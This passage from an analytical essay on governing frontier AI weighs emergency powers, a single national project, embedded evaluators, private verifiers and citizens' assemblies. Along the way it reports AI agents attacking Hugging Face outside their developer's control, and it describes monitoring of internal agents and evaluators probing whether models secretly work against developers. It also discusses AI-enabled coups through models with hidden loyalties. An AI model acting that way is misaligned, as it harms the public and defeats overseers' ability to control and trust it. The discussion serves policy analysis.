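The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, would have faced one vote in Congress, by simple majority. The two weeks from 12 June ended on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls four days later. The escalator limits how long a power lasts, not how severely officials use it, so it would have put much more pressure on a voluntary testing scheme than on the order that shut two models down. Ackerman partly addressed this gap by adding committees with an opposition majority and the power to demand secret documents. Such a committee could have read Amazon's report in June.

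A bigger difficulty is that Ackerman designed the escalator for terrorist attacks, after which the danger of a second strike gradually fades. The danger from AI grows as models improve, so the case for reviewing them may be strongest just as the threshold reaches 80%. At that point 21 senators could end all review, and a rich industry might persuade that many fairly easily. The president could also restart the escalator by treating each new model as a separate emergency, unless a court stopped him.

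Ackerman would presumably answer that a permanent danger calls for an ordinary law, which needs no 80% vote. The escalator would have given Congress a little over six months to write one before the threshold got that high. Congress took 13 years to pass its law on genetic discrimination, so six months is optimistic, and the powers could lapse in the same week as a dangerous release. A sensible version for AI might apply the rising votes only to the power to withhold or withdraw models, and exempt a basic duty to let officials test new ones. Testing, the least intrusive part of the system, would then continue if Congress failed to act.

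### A single national project

Some people want the government to run frontier AI development itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. In June of that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would draw the leading laboratories into one secure project by about 2027 or 2028. He argued that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence.

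The government would combine the companies' chips, staff and research behind military-grade security. That would make it harder for China to steal model weights. It would also end the race between American companies. If the project led its nearest foreign competitor by a year, its managers could spend some of that year on safety without worrying that a domestic competitor would overtake them.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, weighed these benefits in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agreed that merging would slow the race within the West, but thought it could also alarm China into racing harder. They were also unsure how it would affect security, since a single project could be better guarded but would be a more tempting target. They tentatively opposed the idea because one project would concentrate power. Competing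 companies can expose each other's misconduct, customers can switch between them, and a government that depends on several suppliers cannot easily control them all. A merged project would remove most of these checks.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, describes the worst case. Anyone who seizes a state has always needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, analysts and officials, a leader might no longer need those people to cooperate.

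The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly build AI systems that obey them personally rather than the law. Somebody could secretly train a model to serve one person's interests, and that loyalty might persist in the successors the model helped to build. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking. A single national project increases this last danger most, because nobody outside it would have comparable systems to detect or resist a plot.

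Much of this is speculative. Armies and ministries still depend on people, and the argument assumes that AI systems will replace enough of them while someone stays in control of the AI. The July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents suggests that even developers cannot always control their own agents, which would be a problem for a plotter as well as for everyone else.

Aschenbrenner accepts that control of superintelligence will bring enormous power, but denies that leaving it with companies would spread that power out. AI that speeds up AI research could let one laboratory pull far ahead, and its chief executive would then hold the power that Forethought fears giving to a president. Aschenbrenner would rather trust a government with courts, elections, a professional military and a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. Other defenders can add that a government project could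 include safeguards Forethought recommends. Congress could require models that refuse to help anyone break the constitution, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and access for the courts and the opposition to systems as capable as the president's.

The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent for such oversight. Congress funded it while most members did not know what it was, and Harry Truman did not get a full briefing on the bomb until nearly two weeks after he became president. In 2026, the administration would not publish the rules of a voluntary testing scheme, so it would probably not welcome opposition auditors into a secret laboratory.

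A government that starts by regulating separate companies can still merge them later if a foreign threat becomes urgent. Splitting up a national project would be much harder, because the people who controlled its most capable systems would have to agree to it. Rules for all frontier developers could also provide most of the benefits that defenders of a national project want, such as better security and a pause that binds everyone, and the executive could enforce those rules without owning the models.

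## Independent supervisors inside the companies

Even good rules for frontier developers need somebody to check that the companies obey them. Officials have the legal powers, but few can interpret the records of a training run. The companies' engineers can, but they would be judging their own employer's products. Specialists who work for neither a developer nor a politician might have the engineers' knowledge and less of a stake in the result, since they would hold no shares in the company and would not have to win an election.

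Independent supervision resembles guardianship, since the supervisors' claim to authority rests on their specialist knowledge, but most people who favour it want to give them only the power to refuse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) traces that power to the Roman tribunes, who could forbid an official act but could not run the state. A modern tribune could block the release of a model without deciding what the company should build instead.

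### Evaluators with desks in the building

Until recently, outside testers usually got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Some of the risk also lies in a company's procedures, such as how staff respond to an alarm, which testers cannot learn about by questioning a model.

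Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators, the first of his three steps, was meant to fix this. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question any redaction without revealing the redacted text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

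So far METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level, where evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without permission.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will study whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest use of reinforcement learning so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. In *OpenAI Somewhat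 Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe much tighter terms than METR had at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
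| What they see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with three exclusions | Code, data and training results for agreed models and questions | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Whom they can question | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| What they can publish | Findings, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
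| Power to stop work | None | None | None |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's employees use. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

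Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Evaluators can therefore use an employee's tip to decide where to look, but the public may never learn what the employee said. Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration, and all three have criticised the new terms for making it easy to hide things.

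OpenAI and Apollo were disputing the arrangement within three weeks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of reducing the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That report would still be useful, because Apollo has kept the right to explain what it could not see.

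### What METR found

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models in risk reports, and METR reviews parts of them. On 20 October, METR published its review of the August report's assessment of misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. It published its review of the section on AI that automates research on 5 November.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR wrote that it did not think an earlier Anthropic report, from February, adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR objected to the sample size and how the questions were framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Both the report and the review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applied to Claude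 Mythos Preview. Each new model can make a review like this out of date. Anthropic deserves credit for letting an outsider publish such criticism, but the review did not oblige it to change anything.

Publicity can be enough to change what a company does. In October, after three weeks of testing, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI now says it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models. But better monitoring is a much smaller concession than abandoning a release, and no one yet knows whether a critical report could make a company do that.

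Independent supervisors also have a great deal to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up.

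### Who pays the inspectors, and who employs them

Krell was responding to Anthropic's comparison of its evaluators with bank inspectors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main American bank regulators, keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks. It covers its costs by charging every bank it supervises, and a bank that dislikes an examiner's findings cannot withhold the fee.

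No such levy funds embedded evaluators. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and a workspace. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, while nonprofits would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Some evaluators have signed an open letter arguing that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business.

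The history of Enron, an American energy company, suggests they have a point. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from it in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop Enron. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, a partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, lost his role on the account after Enron complained. Enron went bankrupt that December, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies the following year. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and set up a board, funded by a levy, to inspect the auditors.

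Nonprofits that use their own money avoid this temptation, but they still depend on the company for access, and a group that has built its research around that access would suffer if the company did not renew the agreement. An independent firm may also hope to be bought. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when inspectors work for the company they inspect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It initially gave Boeing 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, and by late 2016 Boeing had 79. These covered MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw the approximately 1,500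 employees who did this work across Boeing. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. After the first, FAA analysts estimated that the uncorrected design might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency had the legal power to ground the aircraft but let it fly while Boeing worked on a fix. Delegating the checks to Boeing explains part of the disaster, but the FAA's failure to act on its own estimate points to another weakness.

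### Ladders and final orders

Bank supervisors usually start by asking a question. They then send a warning that the bank must answer by a deadline, then issue a formal order, and in the worst case revoke the bank's licence. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the milder steps work only if bankers believe supervisors would use the harsher ones. A warning from someone who can freeze a product gets a faster reply than the same warning from a visiting researcher without that power.

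The intermediate powers are the most useful precedent for AI. In February 2018, after a scandal over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it repaired its controls. The cap lasted until June 2025, and the bank kept serving customers throughout. A similar order could let an AI company keep selling its existing models while it fixed a problem in the training of the next.

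If Transluce, an evaluator at OpenAI, disagrees with the company over access or redactions, it can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which also gets the unredacted report. The committee can halt a release, so on this point OpenAI has gone further than Amodei's original plan, which included no power to act. But the decision stays within OpenAI's own foundation. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that no laboratory had said who outside the company could stop anything.

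The collapse of Credit Suisse shows that a system of escalating supervisory measures is not enough either. Between 2018 and 2022 the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site inspections of the bank and identified 382 points on which it had to act, 113 of them rated as high or critical risks. Clients withdrew about 110 billion francs in the last three months of 2022, and in March 2023 the government arranged over a weekend for a rival, UBS, to buy the bank. FINMA had also granted Credit Suisse relief from capital requirements in 2017, which a parliamentary inquiry later criticised.

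FINMA blamed the bank's managers and the limits of its own powers, and asked parliament for the right to impose fines. It had a point, because a supervisor will be slow to use its strongest measures if they might set off the panic it fears. But FINMA also had measures short of closing the bank, and it used some of them. It kept finding problems without increasing the pressure to match, which may have taught Credit Suisse that it could leave them unfixed. An AI supervisor might make the same mistake if its only serious power were to shut down a company's whole research programme.

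### A named owner and a power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose turning evaluators into supervisors, at first by contract. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would run it. Supervisors inside a laboratory would take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Somebody who does not report to the chief executive would hold the power to stop a short, published list of actions:

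- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing;
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, a closed test environment.

They also want a person, rather than a committee, to be responsible for each consequential decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the action. Afterwards it would record what happened. The supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that named any executive who overrode a warning but left out the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object safely. Under this scheme, OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would have left a record of who made it and who argued against it.

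Naming the people responsible for decisions can make them timid. Surgeons whose death rates are public can improve their figures by refusing the sickest patients, and an executive might choose whatever is easiest to defend. The paper proposes reviewing how a person decided instead of how things turned out. Someone who disclosed the evidence and answered the objections in writing would have a defence even if the model later did harm, while someone who ignored a warning would not. That seems right, although the public may not accept the distinction after a disaster.

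The supervisor would have to explain itself too. It would need evidence to impose a stop, and the company could appeal quickly. Only the independent body could extend an emergency stop. The supervisor would also record its decisions not to act, which would have been the most valuable record at Credit Suisse. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop, since an untested power may not work. A company can already publish who makes its decisions and how long it takes to build and to check, without waiting for its rivals.

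Contracts are weakest when the stakes are highest, because a company that might lose years of work to a stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that the stops take effect only once enough companies have signed, as many treaties do. It cites the New York clearing house, an association through which banks settled payments with each other before the United States had a central bank. The clearing house examined members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed. Expulsion hurt banks because they needed the clearing house to do business. Leaving an AI safety contract would hurt a company much less, unless cloud providers, insurers or large customers refused to deal with companies that left.

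For now, courts and officials are the outsiders who can force a company to stop. California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that no evaluator's contract covers, but it usually begins after the harm.

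### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators to supervise AI companies. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum tolerable rate of some kind of harm, and the regulators would be responsible for achieving them. Every AI company would have to buy services from one of them but could choose which. The regulators would compete to invent better and cheaper methods, and they could pay salaries that a public agency cannot. This addresses the pacing problem because the legislature would decide only the goals and leave the technical rules to people who can change them quickly.

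In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI later that year, proposes a voluntary system. Government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The certifiers would examine the whole company instead of individual models, because models change almost weekly and a threshold written for one generation can miss the next. They could also pass safety information between rivals who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

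Under both schemes, verifiers have an incentive to compete by being lenient. Suppose a verifier has *n* clients who pay equal fees, and one of them does not deserve to pass. If the verifier fails that client, it loses one fee. If it passes the client, it keeps the fee but has a chance *p* of being caught and losing its licence and all *n* fees. Leniency is therefore profitable whenever *p* is less than 1/*n*. For a verifier with 30 clients, a chance of being caught above about 3% is enough to make leniency unprofitable. If three verifiers evenly split the six companies that signed the White House Accord, each would have two clients, and leniency would be profitable whenever the chance of being caught was below 50%. Reputation and conscience would help, but frontier AI has so few customers that the threat of losing a licence is a weak deterrent.

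Hadfield and Clark rely on government to monitor results and withdraw the licences of regulators that fall short. This works where accidents are common enough to count. Suppose government tolerated a 0.1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe and a lax regulator let its clients run a 1% yearly chance. The lax regulator would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, against 99% for a strict one, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that a regulator was strict. Officials would have to study near misses and inspect the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise they were hoping the regulators would supply.

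Governments would also have to be willing to withdraw a verifier's licence. After Andersen's collapse, only four large accounting firms were left. When prosecutors caught one of them, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters, they let it pay $456 million in 2005 instead of indicting it, partly because an indictment might have destroyed it. Governments that license only two or three AI verifiers could be similarly reluctant to shut one down.

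Ball's framework also lets government revoke a certifier's licence. Developers who want to keep their legal protection therefore have some reason to avoid a certifier that might lose its licence. Deceitful or reckless developers would lose the protection anyway. But the protection covers misuse by customers, so a developer whose main danger lay in its internal research would gain less by joining. OpenAI's own agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without any customer's involvement. People harmed by a customer's misuse could also lose their claim against the developer because a private body had been too lenient in certifying it.

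Rosenbacke and colleagues' common fund removes the reason for leniency more directly, provided that companies do not choose their own supervisors, because a verifier would lose no income by failing a company. The drawback is that verifiers would no longer compete for clients, and that competition was supposed to produce better methods. A government could preserve some competition by comparing verifiers' work on the same model and giving more assignments to those that find more problems. Illinois could try something similar before its audits begin in 2028 by having the state assign the auditors and collect the fees.

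## Stakeholder committees and citizens' assemblies

An auditor whom the state assigns and pays still needs a standard to audit against, and somebody has to decide what that standard requires. If Dahl was right that expertise cannot settle how much danger to accept, the people who would live with the danger should have a say. A government can invite organised interests, such as unions, insurers, companies and campaign groups, to bargain over the standard. It can also pick ordinary people by lot, as courts pick jurors, and give them time to study the question.

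### Governance coordinating committees

Marchant concluded from the pacing problem that no single regulator could keep up with a new technology. In 2015 he and Wendell Wallach, a scholar at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, proposed a "governance coordinating committee" in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They used nanotechnology as a cautionary example. Federal agencies, university centres, standards bodies and companies had worked on its risks at the same time and produced more than a dozen voluntary schemes, but nobody had reconciled them.

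Marchant and Wallach compared the missing body to an orchestra's conductor, who plays no instrument. The committee would have four main jobs:

- collecting every rule, code and proposal for a technology in one place;
- finding gaps and contradictions, and warning of new problems that no scheme covers;
- bringing companies, officials, researchers and campaigners together to negotiate remedies;
- telling journalists and the public which dangers are close and which are speculative.

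The committee's staff would look for a remedy in soft law first and ask for legislation only if nothing milder would work. This would give the committee a little bargaining power, since it could warn an industry that the alternative was a slower and more bureaucratic agency.

The committee would have no legal power. Its influence would depend on its reputation, which it could earn only by being influential. Marchant and Wallach admitted that this was circular, but hoped that a respected retired leader from industry, government, the armed forces or academia would get the committee started. A steering committee would represent officials, companies, campaign groups, scientists and concerned citizens. Its members would have a stake in the outcome, unlike the 12 to 20 disinterested experts on a typical National Research Council panel, and they would not have to reach a consensus.

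Marchant and Wallach thought funding was probably the hardest problem. The International Council on Nanotechnology, the closest precedent, had charged its industry members $50,000 a year, which made some campaign groups reluctant to join. Marchant and Wallach preferred money from a legislature, a foundation or a mixture of public and private sources. The Health Effects Institute, for example, gets its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry.

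Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, described a pilot project that had begun in 2016. It would start with an international committee and add national and regional ones. They suggested AI for the trial because opinions about it had not yet hardened, unlike opinions about genetically modified food. They also proposed a Global Congress to launch the project, write guidelines for algorithms whose workings nobody can explain, and identify uses for which such algorithms should never be allowed.

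The organisers planned a congress in Prague for April 2020 but had to postpone it because of the pandemic. The committee never came into being. In 2023 Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, complained that the world still had no comprehensive register of AI incidents, and they proposed a Global AI Observatory to fill gaps of this kind. Wallach and Marchant had foreseen part of the difficulty in 2018, when they wrote that existing institutions, whose cooperation the committee needed, would refuse to join a body that might take over their ideas and authority.

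Industry can also dominate a forum open to all. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, has many nonprofit members, but Wallach and colleagues judged that leading companies mainly controlled it and that it had done little beyond expressing support for international governance. They also found that civil society had a limited role in writing technical standards. Mixed funding would help reduce industry's influence, but it would not give a small charity the staff to attend every meeting.

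### Enforcing soft law

Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez later counted how many voluntary schemes had any means of enforcement. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* describes their database of 634 AI programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of which dated from the last three years of that period. Governments created 36% of the programmes. Only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, while roughly 440 programmes mentioned none. Even the 30% figure is generous, because an internal committee or a set of indicators counts as a mechanism, and a company can mention one without using it.

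Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that soft-law measures are "inherently imperfect" because governments cannot enforce them directly, but argues that others can. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he points out that leading journals publish stem-cell research only if the scientists show that they followed agreed standards. This works because academic scientists need to publish in those journals. AI companies can announce their results on their own websites, so journals have little power over them.

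Insurers and courts can put pressure on companies to manage risks. Wallach and Marchant report that insurers, having learned from the enormous claims over asbestos, increasingly require firms that handle nanomaterials to adopt a risk management programme as a condition of cover. Courts can treat a voluntary standard as evidence of what a careful company would do, which helps the victims of a company that ignored it.

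Wallach and Marchant also saw a role for the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices and has treated a company's breach of its public promises as deception. On that theory, the commission could pursue a signatory of the White House Accord for breaking its pledges, even though the accord is unenforceable. The theory also gives companies a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. A company that wants to drop a commitment can usually rewrite it first, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their safety policies.

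### ICANN and the end of American stewardship

The internet's naming system shows that a stakeholder community can hold real power over an institution. Computers find web addresses through a directory whose top level, the root zone, lists who runs endings such as .com and .de. ICANN, a Californian nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates that list. For its first 18 years it did so under an arrangement with the US Commerce Department, which approved changes to the root zone and could have given the contract to somebody else. Other governments resented having one government as steward of a system the whole world used, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013.

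In March 2014 the department offered to give up its role if the internet's users and operators could agree on a replacement. The plan had to keep the system secure, stable and open, and it could not put another government or an intergovernmental body in charge. Domain companies, engineers, businesses, civil society groups and officials spent two years negotiating the plan. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused a request from four American states to block the handover.

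The negotiators saw that the American contract had also kept ICANN's directors in check, because the directors knew they could lose it. They insisted that the community should get powers of its own before the contract ended. New bylaws created the Empowered Community, made up of five groups that represent generic domain names, national domains, internet address registries, ordinary users and governments. Together the groups can:

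- reject ICANN's budgets, strategic plans and ordinary changes to its bylaws;
- block changes to its most important bylaws, which need their approval;
- remove a single director or the entire board;
- take ICANN to an independent panel whose rulings bind it.

Removing ICANN's whole board requires a petition, a public forum, and then the support of four groups with no more than one objecting. No single industry can therefore dismiss the directors or protect them from dismissal, even though registries and registrars pay for most of ICANN's work through their fees. This process satisfies Bovens's definition of accountability better than any AI company's arrangements do, because the community can act without the directors' permission.

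ICANN's Empowered Community has never dismissed the board. The biggest public test of ICANN's stewardship since 2016 began in November 2019, when a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, agreed to pay $1.135 billion for the registry that runs .org. Many charities feared higher prices. ICANN's board refused its consent in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to. As with OpenAI's restructuring, a state official with legal power over a nonprofit probably influenced the outcome more than the members' formal rights did.

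The transition took two and a half years, or more than eight doublings of AI time horizons on METR's trend. That is an argument for building such a community early, since it could then use its powers within months of getting them. The larger obstacle to copying ICANN is that it controls something everybody needs. A company that left the common root would cut itself off from most of the internet, but it could leave a stakeholder committee on AI and lose very little. An AI version would need control over something developers cannot easily do without, such as cloud computing or government contracts.

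### Dahl's minipopulus

Stakeholder bodies hear mainly from people who are already organised, and organisation is now easy to fake. The air quality board for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 emails against a plan to phase out gas appliances before voting it down. The Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reports that a consultant took credit for the campaign, which used a platform that advertises itself as AI-powered. The platform's managers deny using AI in this case, but at least three of the supposed senders said they had submitted nothing. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. California's legislature has since passed a bill that bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency.

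A lottery is harder to flood because the organisers choose whom to invite. In *Democracy and Its Critics*, Dahl proposed an assembly chosen by lottery, which he called a "minipopulus". About a thousand citizens would deliberate on one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their conclusions. They could meet through telecommunications, hold hearings, commission research and call on specialists and staff. One minipopulus might choose the most important issues for public debate, and others would take one issue each. They would supplement the legislature rather than replace it.

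Dahl's idea answers the guardians' argument that most people lack the necessary knowledge. A country cannot teach every voter about nuclear strategy or machine learning, but it can teach a thousand of them. If the thousand resemble the public, their verdict is good evidence of what the public would think given the same time to learn.

An assembly's size affects how closely its votes match public opinion. With a properly random sample of 1,000 people, the share who favour a policy will be within about 3 percentage points of the share in the whole population 19 times out of 20. With 150 people the margin is about 8 points, so an assembly could easily vote 55–45 for a policy that most of the country opposes. These figures assume that everyone invited accepts, but most people decline. Organisers can correct for age, sex, education and region, but it is hard to correct for a willingness to spend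 several weekends discussing public policy.

On METR's trend, the tasks that AI models can manage would also become about ten times longer during the minipopulus's year of deliberation. Any advice it gave on a particular model would be out of date by the end, but its view on how much risk of a mass-casualty attack is acceptable in return for faster medical research would last longer, because people's values change more slowly than models do. Officials or supervisors could apply that judgement to each new model.

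### Asking citizens about AI

Most recent exercises have been smaller and faster than Dahl's. Many use Deliberative Polling, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed and now runs from Stanford. Randomly sampled participants fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups, question experts who disagree and then answer the same questionnaire again. The change in their answers is an estimate of how information and discussion affect people's opinions. California 100's *California Considers* counts more than 120 such projects in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Californians and Texans who deliberated about energy moved towards a more comprehensive approach to policy.

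| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | A research model, and one new principle for Claude |
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should treat users | Advice to Meta |
| Taiwan's digital ministry, 2024 | About 450 people | Scam advertisements, many using deepfakes | A law within four months |
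| Engaged California, 2026 | More than 2,700 Californians | AI and work | A report that state agencies must use where practicable |
| European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | About 150 people from all 27 EU states | Democratic resilience, including AI | 23 recommendations to the European Commission |

Participants in Anthropic's exercise proposed and voted on principles online, and about half of what they chose matched the constitution Anthropic already used to train Claude. Researchers then trained a model on the public's version. It did as well as the standard model on tests of language and mathematics and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution, but it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

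Meta's participants mostly accepted that a chatbot could behave like a human and draw on earlier conversations, so long as users knew about it. Both companies chose the questions, and neither asked whether it should release a more powerful model or how fast it should work. Whoever sets the agenda can leave out the hardest decisions, which is why Dahl wanted one minipopulus only to set the agenda.

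Taiwan's exercise had the clearest effect. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and picked about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met online in groups of about ten, moderated by software. More than 85% backed a package of measures that included making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for losses from unverified ones. Parliament passed a law with similar rules that July. Unlike a panel on whether to halt a training run, the exercise had a narrow question, a public already angry about scams, and a sponsoring ministry that was also drafting the legislation.

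Critics doubt that amateurs can judge a subject this technical. Defenders usually reply that amateurs can learn enough to choose between policies if specialists explain what each would do. Many people also seem to want that division of labour. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set guardrails for AI. But whoever writes a panel's briefings can steer its decisions, and the flu experiment that Dahl borrowed shows that wording alone can change people's choices. Deliberative Polls address this by asking an advisory group with opposing views to vet the materials. For frontier AI, however, companies hold much of the evidence, so the advisers may not know what the briefing has left out.

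Governments can also ignore an assembly's recommendations. In France 150 randomly chosen citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy in 2020, after President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter". He dropped or diluted many of them, and the members later gave his government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. British Columbia avoided this in 2004 by promising in advance to hold a referendum on whatever voting system its assembly of 160 citizens recommended. Nearly 58% of voters approved the proposal, short of the 60% that the government had required, so it failed in a public vote rather than being dropped by a minister.

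The European Commission has made a weaker promise. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the panel's proposals, which followed three sessions over three months, will "inform" the Commission's work on democratic resilience, which does not commit it to adopting any of them.

### California's state-run programme

California has gone furthest in making deliberation a regular part of government. It first used its online platform, Engaged California, after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. More than 900 people weighed 19 policy options, according to *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion piece by people involved in the programme. They write that the resulting plan is already shaping decisions about buried power lines and building permits.

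The statewide exercise on AI opened on 7 May 2026. Until 2 July, anyone could fill in a questionnaire about AI and work (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026), and a smaller group then held live discussions. California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) promised that this group would reflect the state's workforce. Respondents said on the questionnaire whether they wanted to be considered for the group, so any selection was among volunteers. Engaged California's *What we heard* counts 2,700 participants, a small fraction of the number of emails that one campaign sent about gas appliances.

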